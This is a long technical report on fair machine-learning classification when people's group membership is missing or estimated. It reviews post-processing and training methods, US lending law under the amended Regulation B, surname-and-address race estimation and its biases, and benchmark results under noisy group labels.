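Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, reach the same rule from a different direction. They start with the most accurate blind classifier and work out which of its decisions to reverse. Reversing a decision loses accuracy in proportion to the classifier's confidence, and it changes the disparity in proportion to D(x). The bias score is the ratio of the two:

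$$s(x)=\frac{(2\hat Y-1)\,D(x)}{2P(Y=\hat Y\mid x)-1}$$

The lender reverses decisions in order of score, highest first, until the disparity is within the tolerance. If the groups are the same size, an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying and an 80% chance of belonging to group 1 has a score of 12. An applicant who certainly belongs to group 1 and has a 60% chance of repaying has a score of 10. The lender refuses the first applicant sooner because their chance of repaying is closer to 50%. Reversing every decision with a score above 1/λ gives exactly the threshold rule.

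To find the stopping point, the lender sorts a validation sample by score and tries each person's score as the limit. It keeps the most accurate result whose disparity, measured on true groups, is within the tolerance.

Equalized odds requires two scores per person, one for each outcome, and a straight line that separates the decisions to reverse from the rest. On synthetic data, tightening the tolerance from 15 points to 1 restored some decisions that had been reversed at the looser tolerance. So under equalized odds, no single ranking shows whose decision is the most biased.

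### What poor group estimates cost

The true groups in the validation sample protect the fairness limit even when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If the estimates are off by ε on average and the sample has N people, Chen and colleagues bound the two kinds of damage, up to constants, by

$$\text{lost accuracy}\lesssim\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},\qquad\text{excess disparity}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

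Poor estimates therefore reduce accuracy, while a small validation sample can reduce both accuracy and fairness. The theorem also assumes that no applicant's chance of repaying is very close to 50%, which would be false for most lenders.

The experiments roughly follow this pattern. On Adult, with 5,000 validation records, the disparity on new people was below or close to each limit. On COMPAS, with only 1,056 records, the disparities on new people differed considerably from the limits. Accuracy was also lower than for an earlier post-processing method that used each person's group.

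The largest test used about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with sex or age as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the criterion. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then disparity in points.

| Prediction and group | Uncorrected | Bias scores, 1-point limit | Threshold shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | 81.9 / 23.8 | 79.3 / 4.0 | 71.7 / 3.8 |
| Attractive, age | 82.0 / 24.7 | 76.9 / 2.0 | 71.4 / 3.4 |
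| Big nose, sex | 84.1 / 44.9 | 83.2 / 1.7 | 78.2 / 0.5 |
| Big nose, age | 84.5 / 21.0 | 83.6 / 2.4 | 80.1 / 1.3 |
| Bags under eyes, sex | 85.2 / 19.0 | 83.1 / 1.7 | 80.2 / 1.7 |
| Bags under eyes, age | 85.6 / 13.7 | 83.6 / 1.8 | 81.7 / 1.6 |

Bias scores removed most of the disparity and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 5.1 points, but disparity on new photographs still exceeded the 1-point limit in all six results. Threshold shifting was surprisingly inaccurate for a method that uses each person's group. It had no adjustable tolerance here, one of the flaws Cruz and Hardt found in such comparisons, but a point or two of tolerance seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in accuracy.

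Chen and colleagues also tested deliberately worsened estimates. Adding random noise to the estimated probabilities of outcome and group mostly lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the disparity stayed near its limit. Weakening the group predictor did no visible harm either. But the weakened predictor still classified sex correctly in more than 95% of photographs, so the test is little evidence of what would happen for a lender whose predictor is right 70% of the time.

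A harder test took the joint probabilities of outcome and group from CLIP, a general model that measures how well a caption fits an image, without training CLIP on these photographs. With a limit of 5 points, the disparity fell from 24 points to 1, and accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.9%. With a limit of 1 point, the disparity on new photographs was 5.4 points.

### When the group predictor also measures the disparity

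Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, extend the rule to overlapping groups and to more than two possible decisions. Their method, LinearPost, chooses the decision y with the smallest value of

$$r(x,y)+\sum_k w(y,k)\,g(x,k)$$

Here r(x,y) is the expected loss from decision y, g(x,k) is the predicted probability of belonging to group k, and the weights w come from a linear program. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision under demographic parity, this reduces to the earlier threshold rule.

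The linear program calculates each group's approval rate from predicted probabilities instead of true groups, so the predictor needs to be calibrated. For example, of the people it gives an 80% chance of belonging to a group, 80% should belong to it. Suppose the lender's predictor gives 95% for people in the north and 5% for those in the south, when the correct figures are 80% and 20%. Its best guess for each person is the same as before, so its accuracy hasn't changed. But the lender now moves the cut-offs only to 0.61 and 0.39. The lender calculates a disparity of zero, but the true disparity is 8 points.

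Xian and Zhao prove a bound on the disparity in terms of the predictor's multicalibration error. Multicalibration requires calibration within many subsets of people as well as overall. This matters because a predictor could be right on average but wrong among the people the lender approves. Errors in the repayment score reduce accuracy instead, and reduce it more when the tolerance is small. In their experiments, LinearPost's advantage over other methods appeared at small disparities.

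A lender that knows the true group of enough applicants can check the group predictor's calibration directly, or use those true groups to choose the final size of the threshold shift, as Chen and colleagues do. If it has to borrow a group predictor trained on another population, it may be unable to do either.

### Several attributes at once

A lender may want parity across race and sex together. Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, treat every combination as its own group, so two sexes and three races make six. Each group m has a share $p_m$ and a price $\lambda_m$, which may be negative. For demographic parity with equal costs for both kinds of error, their rule simplifies to

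$$P(Y=1\mid x)>\frac12+\sum_m\lambda_m\left[\frac{P(\text{group }m\mid x)}{p_m}-1\right]$$

An applicant's cut-off rises with the probability that they belong to a group with a positive Lagrange multiplier and falls with the probability that they belong to a group with a negative one. Yang and colleagues derive similar rules for ratio limits and for equal accuracy across groups.

The group weights become harder to find as the number of groups grows. The experiments used a grid search, and with ten candidate values per weight, six groups require testing a million combinations. Yang and colleagues suggest solving an optimisation problem instead when there are many groups. Rare combinations of groups also leave few people from whom to estimate the probabilities.

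One version of the method puts estimated probabilities directly into the formula. The other trains a new classifier, using each person's cut-off to weight the errors. If the cut-off is 0.56, wrongly approving that person has a weight of 0.56 and wrongly refusing them has a weight of 0.44.

On Adult and COMPAS, both versions usually balanced accuracy and disparity better than LinearPost, bias scores and the reductions approach, especially in the blind setting. The training version often beat the formula version, by more on COMPAS. In theory both recover the same optimal classifier, so the difference must come from estimation or fitting. COMPAS is small, and the training version only has to find the boundary between approval and refusal, whereas the formula version needs accurate repayment probabilities near every cut-off. The published plots show one point for each set of penalties, so they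 don't show how reliably a lender could choose penalties in advance to meet a given limit.

Zhang and colleagues found an equivalent formula for more than two decisions, with a separate adjustment for each combination of group and decision. They prove that training with the formula and modifying an existing model's probabilities both approach the same optimum as the data grow.

### Learning the correction from a training penalty

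Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, avoid estimating group probabilities as a separate step. They leave the existing model alone and train a small correction T(x) that they add to its output:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=f_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)$$

Training minimizes the average difference between the old and new outputs, plus λ times a fairness penalty. The penalty can come from almost any constrained training method that uses one. Calculating it requires data on people whose groups are known, but the first term requires only features. Since T depends only on the features, the lender doesn't need to know a person's group when it decides.

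For linear regression, replacing prediction error with distance from the old model loses no information. The old model's errors are uncorrelated with the features, so any other linear model's average squared error equals the old model's plus the average squared distance between their predictions. The old model's error is constant, so minimizing the distance plus the penalty gives the same answer as minimizing the error plus the penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues prove this equivalence for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

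The proof doesn't cover neural networks, or corrections simpler than the original model. In experiments on four data sets about income, reoffending and school exams, a linear correction still matched the trade-offs of full constrained training, including for networks with three hidden layers. On Adult, the linear correction took 11.7 and 14.8 minutes to produce a full trade-off curve for two penalties, compared with 85.4 and 113.4 minutes for constrained training.

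Ţifrea and colleagues describe all earlier post-processing methods as requiring group membership at decision time. That overlooks Menon and Williamson's rule, which can use estimated group probabilities instead. FRAPPÉ's advantage over the threshold formula is that it also handles continuous attributes, such as the proportion of an ethnic group in a community.

The learned correction depends on more than the group. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, it was strongly correlated with marital status and family relationship even among people of the same sex. Both features help predict income, and using them probably improves the trade-off. But two women with the same original score can receive different corrections because only one is married.

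Ţifrea and colleagues also tested FRAPPÉ on Adult with most of the group labels removed. In the most extreme case, they kept labels for 0.1% of the training set, fewer than 50 people. Constrained training then did no better than a crude rule that gives the favourable outcome to a random share of people and keeps the model's predictions for everyone else. FRAPPÉ reached a similarly low gap in false positive rates and was much more accurate.

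They attribute this to constrained training fitting one model to two objectives with very different amounts of data. Long training overfits the penalty to the few people with group labels, and stopping early leaves the model poor at predicting income. With FRAPPÉ, the base model can learn from everyone before the correction begins.

This was a proof of concept on one data set, and the remaining labels were correct and came from the same population as the rest. It doesn't show what happens when people with particular features or outcomes withhold their group. A lender with so few labels also couldn't confirm the result for itself, because with 25 people in each group and rates near 50%, the margin of error on a measured disparity is about 28 percentage points.

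## US lending, where race is estimated from names and addresses

Most US lenders outside the mortgage market have no record of their applicants' race, because federal rules don't let them ask. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and extended it to race in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Not knowing these things makes it harder for a lender to discriminate on purpose, but also harder to discover that its model disadvantages a group.

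The ban has three main exceptions. Mortgage lenders have to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders. A revised CFPB rule will require many lenders to small businesses to collect data on the businesses' owners starting January 1, 2028. Any lender may also ask for this information to check its own compliance, in what is called a "self-test", if it tells applicants that they don't have to answer. When someone doesn't answer, the lender may fill in some details from the person's appearance or surname, so even self-test data can contain guesses.

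### What lenders may do with race

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Until then, a lender could violate Regulation B with a policy that looked neutral but harmed one group more than others, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy couldn't meet as well. The amended regulation no longer applies this test, which lawyers call disparate impact and Regulation B called the "effects test".

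Disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, is still illegal. It includes using neutral-looking criteria as proxies for race, if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by race. A credit-scoring system may use age but no other protected characteristic, and a lender may not consider self-test answers when it evaluates creditworthiness. The new rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which had been a legal way to direct loans to underserved groups.

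Disparate-impact claims are still possible under other laws. The Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders, who do record race, still face them. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Federal enforcement has largely stopped. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

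The CFPB's rule may not last either. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

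For ordinary consumer credit, such as car loans and credit cards, Regulation B in December 2026 comes to this:

| What a lender might do with race | Does Regulation B allow it? |
|---|---|
| Ask applicants | Generally only for a voluntary self-test |
| Estimate it to audit past decisions | No explicit answer |
| Use it to choose an applicant's cut-off | No |
| Use it only to train the model | No explicit answer, but intentional proxies are illegal |

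Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating race to check their own compliance. The agency declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### Does training on race count as using it?

Group thresholds clearly violate this law, since a lender using them could approve one applicant with a score of 0.45 and refuse another with the same score because of race. Replacing recorded race with an estimate probably doesn't help. A cut-off that varies with the probability of belonging to a racial group, calculated from surname and address, looks very much like an intentional proxy for race.

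Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that constrained training may differ only formally from group thresholds, although it seems safer because the finished model never receives anyone's race. Suppose a function g(x) recovers the group exactly from an applicant's other features. Any rule f(x, group) can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which uses only those features. A sufficiently flexible model trained under a parity constraint will learn a rule of this form that makes the same decisions as group thresholds, because that is the most accurate way to meet the constraint. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should face the same legal scrutiny as group thresholds.

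Features usually reveal the group only in part, and training for parity can then hurt some members of the group it is meant to help. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past employers had hired purely on experience. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men about 11. An ordinary classifier used experience and selected more men. A classifier trained for parity also gave weight to hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but correlated with sex. This made hiring rates nearly equal, but the new classifier rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary one would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men. Similarly, the two-district lender's blind rule cut approvals for members of group 0 who lived in the north.

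Group thresholds avoid this because they select the people most likely to succeed within each group. A designer can also require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision. Lipton and colleagues prove that a blind rule with the same approval rates in each group can't be more accurate than group thresholds. They add that blind training gives designers a reason to collect features that predict the group but not the outcome.

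*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, discusses how such corrections affect incentives. A gender-blind model for selecting students might reach parity by favouring subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A correction meant to help women would then hurt women who apply in machine learning, and might widen the gender divide between the fields.

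Legal scholars disagree about whether designing a model with race in mind is discrimination. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". That would put the methods at serious legal risk, because recent cases on university admissions rule out formal weights for race whatever their purpose. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, rejects the label because it presumes that these methods take from white people something they were entitled to. Kim argues that the uncorrected model was never a neutral measure of merit, because its designers had already made choices that shaped its results.

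Kim's argument is easiest to accept when designers use race to find and repair a fault, such as biased outcome data. It is harder to apply to a constraint that changes the weights of past applicants by race until approval rates match. Even then, a lender that uses blind training instead of group thresholds applies the same rule to two new applicants with identical files, whatever their race. The accuracy comparison also matters less to a US lender, because group thresholds, the more accurate alternative, are illegal.

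The amended regulation strengthens the objection about proxies. Weighting a feature mainly because it raises one group's approval rate could count as using a proxy with the intention of advantaging that group. The amended text and its official commentary don't mention training. But the CFPB justified the change partly by its concern that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, so it is unlikely to view such training favorably.

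### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Auditors who have no record of race usually estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), comes from health research. The CFPB relied on estimated race in its 2013 case against Ally Bank and in other car-loan cases up to 2016. Critics questioned whether the estimates were reliable enough to support actions with large legal and financial consequences.

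For each racial group k, let $n_k$ be the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that group, which census tables provide. Let $\ell_k$ be the share of the group's whole population that lives in the applicant's area. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the applicant belongs to group k is

$$\frac{n_k\,\ell_k}{\sum_j n_j\,\ell_j}$$

where the sum runs over all the groups. Here is the calculation for one applicant, with invented figures.

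| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Members of the group living in this area, per 100,000 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Probability (product divided by 2.55) | 78% | 18% | 4% |

The address raises the probability that this applicant is Black from 50% to 78%, although most of the neighbours may not be Black. If the country has 40 million Black, 200 million white and 60 million other residents, this area has 1,600, 2,000 and 1,200 of them respectively. A third of the area's residents are Black, which is two and a half times the national share. For someone with the same surname in an area that is home to 0.5 of every 100,000 Black residents nationally, 2 of every 100,000 white residents and 1 of every 100,000 others, the probability of being Black is 21%.

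Multiplying the two factors assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* gives a reason to doubt this: people often live near relatives who share their surname. A variant of the method adds a third factor for first names and needs a similar assumption.

### Why the errors are not random

An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. One is to assign each person to their most likely race, or to any race whose probability exceeds some cut-off, and compare the resulting groups. The other is to count each person in every group, weighted by probability. With the second method, the applicant in the table would count as 0.78 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a white one.

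Chen, Kallus and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that either method can overstate or understate the disparity. In their two-neighbourhood town, where the lender approved everyone in the rich area and nobody else, the true disparity is 40 points, but assigning people to their most likely race gives 100. Weighting gives the correct 40, because race makes no difference to decisions within a neighbourhood. If the lender also refuses 20 of the 30 disadvantaged people who live in the rich neighbourhood, the true disparity rises to 60 points, while assigning people gives 80 and weighting gives 32.

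The errors therefore have two sources, one between neighbourhoods and one within them. Income and race both vary with location. A Black applicant in a rich, mostly white area is more likely than most to get a loan, and also more likely to be classified as white by the auditor. Such misclassifications lower the measured approval rate for Black applicants and exaggerate the disparity. Discrimination within a neighbourhood leads the auditor to understate the disparity, because misclassified victims lower the measured approval rate of the group they are assigned to. Chen and colleagues also found that the measured disparity depended heavily on the arbitrary cut-off for assigning race.

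Many audits in lending and insurance use a regression instead of comparing averages, to account for legitimate differences between customers. *How Proxy Race Distorts* examines what happens when such a regression uses estimated race instead of true race. When race is the only variable, the figure for each estimated group is an average of the true groups' figures, weighted by each true group's share of the estimated group.

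Suppose 900 white drivers pay $1,000 each for insurance and 100 Black drivers pay $1,100 each. Estimates of race put 45 white drivers in the Black group and 30 Black drivers in the white group, so they are right for 92.5% of people. The average payment is then $1,061 in the estimated Black group of 115 people and $1,003 in the estimated white group. The measured gap is about $57 instead of $100, despite the high overall accuracy of the estimates.

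That example assumes random errors, which an auditor could correct with known error rates. The study's data on North Carolina voters suggest that this correction would be unsafe. After the regression controlled for other factors, the errors in estimated race were correlated with the unexplained part of the insurance premium. Disparities could therefore look smaller or larger than they did with self-reported race. The premiums were recorded by ZIP code, so the data can't show how insurers treat different people within the same ZIP code.

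Mortgage lenders record race, so estimates can be checked directly against their records. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* reviews two studies, Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018), which found that estimated race exaggerated disparities. A 2024 study of loan approvals by Greenwald and colleagues, which judged race from images, found that estimated race understated disparities. An auditor without true records therefore can't be sure whether estimates overstate or understate a disparity.

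### Bounding the disparity with a small labelled sample

A few records of people's true race can help a lot. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for institutions that have estimated race probabilities for everyone but true race for only a few people. The method calculates two estimates of the disparity and uses the true records to check that the true disparity lies between them.

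For example, a lender might have 100 applicants in each of two districts, north and south. The lender knows that group 1 makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south, but not which applicants belong to the group.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, approved | 52 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Group 0, approved | 10 of 20 | 36 of 80 |
| Everyone, approved | 62 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

The true approval rates are 64% and 46%, a disparity of 18 points, but the lender sees only the bottom row. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group gives estimated approval rates of 59.2% and 50.8%, a disparity of 8.4 points. The other estimate uses the slope of a regression line. Approval rises by 14 points as the probability of belonging to group 1 rises from 20% to 80%, so extending the line to cover 0 to 100% gives a disparity of 14/0.6, or 23.3 points.

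Elzayn and colleagues prove exactly how far each estimate is from the true disparity D. Let b be the estimated probability that a person belongs to group 1. With unlimited data,

$$D_{\text{weighted}}=D-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,A\mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(A)},\qquad D_{\text{slope}}=D+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,b\mid A)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

The first covariance is positive if members of group 1 are approved more often than others with the same estimated probability, as in the north, where the lender approves 65% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. The second is positive if people with a higher estimated probability are approved more often than others in the same true group, as in group 1, where the lender approves 65% in the north and 60% in the south. When both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the slope is too high. When both are negative, the reverse is true. If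 the signs differ, the estimates are either both too high or both too low, so the true disparity lies outside the range between them.

The labelled sample is used to establish these signs. In many cases, this takes far less data than measuring the disparity directly to the same precision. The same calculation works for equal opportunity if it covers only people who would repay and the probabilities are accurate for them.

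On voter data and COMPAS, the bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods, which used less information and so allowed for more possibilities. The bounds can still be useless when location largely decides who gets a loan. In the town where the lender refused 20 disadvantaged residents of the rich neighbourhood, the slope is 200 points.

The method also works for training. The lender limits the slope estimate across all its training records. On the labelled sample, it requires the two covariances to keep the right signs, so that the slope remains an upper limit on the true disparity as the model changes. This reduced the disparity compared with an unconstrained model, and it lost up to 5 percentage points less accuracy than other fair-training methods under the same limit. Both headline figures are best cases. Tests on synthetic data suggest that the method helps most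 when the prediction problem is complex and there are few labelled records.

Those records are hard for a lender to find. The theory covers two groups and assumes that the labelled people come from the same population as everyone else, but people who answer a voluntary self-test may differ from those who don't. Regulation B also bars lenders from considering self-test answers when they evaluate creditworthiness, and it isn't clear whether training a model on the answers would count as considering them. Elzayn and colleagues point to other sources of race data. Meta has used an outside survey company to ask its users about race, and researchers studying US tax audits matched taxpayers to public voter records.

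### Measuring disparity without storing race

LinkedIn has the kind of sample that the Stanford method needs, but it isn't representative, because the 6% of US members who reported their race chose to do so. Osoba and colleagues first tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected figures had the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate accurately, and every model needed its own correction. LinkedIn therefore relies mainly on BISG.

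Its system splits the work between two teams so that neither can connect a member's race to their results. One team holds the race probabilities, and the other holds the model's scores and outcomes. The teams match their encrypted member lists without revealing them. The first team then calculates weighted sums from scores it can't read, and the second decrypts only the totals. The system never assigns anyone to a single race. It also sets a minimum group size, which makes it harder to work out one person's data from a total.

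This kind of encryption allows adding and multiplying by known numbers, which suits the weighted estimate. LinkedIn uses the system in production to test how its AI ranks people and content. The encryption protects members' privacy, but the weighted estimate is still wrong if members of different races with similar names and addresses get different results.

Guessing who belongs to which group also raises a moral objection. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that an algorithm never fully has the standing to assign a gender to another person, but that its guesses sometimes measure a disparity accurately. Critics often confuse the question of legitimacy with the question of accuracy. Dong and Wang would allow guessing only when it helps counter discrimination in a way no other reasonable method can,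 and only with as little harm as possible.

Dong and Wang write about gender but think many of their arguments may apply to race. They use the word "imputation" only for guesses that describe groups as a whole. LinkedIn's totals fit that definition, but a threshold that changes with each applicant's estimated race doesn't, because the guess affects what happens to that applicant.

The EU's AI Act gives constrained training on true groups a firmer legal basis than Regulation B does, because it permits using data on race to correct bias as well as to detect it. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets providers of high-risk systems, including most credit scoring of individuals, process data on racial or ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary for those purposes. Providers may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive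 data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

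## Fourteen classifiers tested on increasingly wrong records

A lender with unreliable group records needs to know which methods tolerate errors. Ghosh and colleagues compared 14 classifiers on the same data while adding more and more errors to the group records. Several stayed fair throughout, but this isn't always evidence that they tolerate errors, because some of the data had little unfairness to remove.

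### The test and its results

The benchmark used four data sets, with sex as the protected attribute. Two came from 2018 California census data and were used to predict who had a job and who had public health insurance. The other two covered law school admissions and hospital readmissions of diabetes patients. At each flip rate from 0.1 to 0.9, Ghosh and colleagues changed recorded sex at random, trained every classifier on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times per rate and always scored fairness on true sex.

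Their fairness measure averages two differences between women and men, one in false positive rates (FPR) and one in true positive rates (TPR):

$$\frac{(\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{women}}-\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{men}})+(\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}}-\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}})}{2}$$

The differences are signed, so they can cancel. If women's false positive rate is 10 points above men's and their true positive rate is 10 points below, the measure is zero, even though both gaps violate equalized odds. Positive and negative values can cancel when averaged over ten runs, so the paper also shows the spread between runs.

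Three of the methods are new to this report. Sample reweighting changes how much each training record counts, so that group and outcome become unrelated in the weighted data. Learned fair representations recode the features to hide sex from the classifier. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second network, which is trained to infer sex from the classifier's predictions.

| Designed for | Method | Result |
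|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Logistic regression, random forest | Accurate, but disparity changed with the flip rate on three data sets |
| Correct records | Sample reweighting, exponentiated gradient | Consistently good |
| Correct records | Grid search, adversarial debiasing | Mostly fair, the second slightly unstable |
| Correct records | Learned fair representations | Inaccurate |
| Correct records | Calibrated equalized odds, reject-option classification | Least fair, even without flips |
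| Wrong records | Distributionally robust constraints | Inaccurate |
| Wrong records | Soft group assignments | Inaccurate, with unstable fairness |
| Wrong records | Mozannar and colleagues' two-step method | Consistently good |
| No records | Adversarially reweighted learning | Consistently good |
| No records | Distributionally robust optimisation | Inaccurate on two data sets |

For most methods, accuracy barely changed as the records got worse. Surprisingly, two methods designed for correct records did better than two of the three designed for wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the more complex methods may not always be necessary.

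The benchmark didn't test either of the two training corrections that rely on known error rates, so its conclusion covers only part of the field. Celis and colleagues' denoised constraint did well in their own tests but was left out because its software didn't support equalized odds. Lamy and colleagues' scaled tolerance wasn't among the 14 classifiers either.

### Two methods that use no group data

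The last two methods in the table use no information about anyone's sex, in training or in decisions. They are designed to improve results for whichever people the model serves worst. In their survey of fairness with incomplete demographic data, Wang and colleagues treat Rawlsian fairness and adversarial learning as two of six families of method. "Rawlsian" refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that institutions should make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

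*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) introduced distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) for this purpose. Its version needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group, whereas the one in the previous comparison of robust constraints starts from recorded groups. This paper's method considers every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original and minimises the worst average loss. If the distance is large enough, one of those reweightings puts all the weight on the smallest group, so the worst average is at least as high as that group's loss.

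In practice, the designer picks a cut-off η and minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\ \ell_i-\eta)^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on person i. People with losses below η have no influence, and the others count in proportion to how far they exceed it. If η is 0.4, someone with a loss of 1.4 counts five times as much as someone with a loss of 0.6.

The method suits products that people stop using if they work badly, such as speech recognisers. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using an autocomplete system, then simulated how the user population would change over time. For tweets in African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and raised the share of people who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%.

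The method is much less suitable for a lender. If a fifth of all decisions are wrong and the smallest group could be a fifth of the population, the worst possible group is exactly the people the model misclassified, who may have nothing else in common. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the groups it implicitly protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

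Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, narrow down the people who can receive extra weight. A second model, the adversary, looks at each person's features and outcome and gives a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1, which should be high where the classifier makes large errors. The training weight is then

$$\lambda_i=1+\frac{n f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

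If four people have values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the first three get a weight of 1.33 and the fourth gets 4. The classifier trains to reduce the weighted loss, the adversary trains to increase it, and they take turns. The adversary is a simple linear model, so it can raise the weights of people with a recognisable combination of features and outcome, but it can't single out errors scattered at random.

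The table shows how well each method ranked positive cases above negative ones in the smallest protected group, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The DRO figures are for the version tuned for the best overall ranking.

| Training method | Adult | Law school | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.875 | 0.824 | 0.774 |
| DRO | 0.933 | 0.729 | 0.704 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.942 | 0.832 | 0.785 |

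Adversarial reweighting also improved the score of the worst-ranked group on Adult and the law-school data, but lowered it on COMPAS from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the weaker results on COMPAS partly to the difficulty of predicting group membership from the other data. A linear model predicted race correctly for 90% of people in Adult and 94% in the law-school data, but only 61% in COMPAS. It predicted sex correctly for 78% of people in COMPAS, no better than predicting that everyone is male.

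Errors in the outcome data hurt both methods. If a borrower repaid but the file shows a default, the model appears to have misjudged that borrower, so the record tends to get more weight. In a test on the Adult dataset, the two methods did about equally well for women until 20% of the outcomes were wrong, after which DRO did much worse.

Neither method aims for equalized odds. Improving the worst-off group can leave the gap between groups unchanged, or widen it if the other group improves more. In Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark, neither method achieved equalized odds on the employment data, even without flips, and both varied considerably between runs on the insurance data. Both were fair and stable on the law-school and diabetes data, but the ordinary classifiers were also roughly fair on those datasets.

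Ghosh and colleagues also praise adversarial reweighting because its fairness did not change on three data sets as the flip rate rose. This follows automatically, since the method never uses recorded sex. They add that a lender would still need good group data to test such a model before use and to monitor it in use.

### What a flip rate of one half reveals

At a flip rate of 0.5, a blind classifier's recorded disparity is zero apart from sampling error. The constraint in exponentiated gradient then has no disparity to correct, so the method becomes ordinary training without sex as an input feature.

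Sample reweighting loses its effect in the same way. The standard weight for people with recorded group a and outcome y is

$$\frac{P(\hat A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(\hat A=a,\ Y=y)}$$

Here are the weights for two equally large groups in which 80% and 50% of people repay.

| Recorded group and outcome | No flips | 20% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 1.75 | 1.35 | 1 |
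| Group 0, repaid | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |

Yet Ghosh and colleagues found that both methods tended to achieve equalized odds whatever the flip rate. At a rate of 0.5, the records carry no useful information about sex, so the fairness can't have come from them. Ordinary training was probably already close to fair on these data sets by this measure. On data where other features carry a large disparity, both methods should return towards that disparity as the records get worse.

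Flip rates above 0.5 don't make the test any harder. For a method that treats the groups alike, a flip rate of 0.9 is equivalent to 0.1 with the group names swapped.

It is therefore puzzling that the disparity of logistic regression and random forest, which used recorded sex as a feature, reportedly rose with the flip rate on two data sets and fell on a third. It should have reversed direction after a flip rate of 0.5. A steady rise or fall would make sense if the classifiers had been trained on flipped records and then tested on correct ones, but Ghosh and colleagues describe flipping the records before splitting the data.

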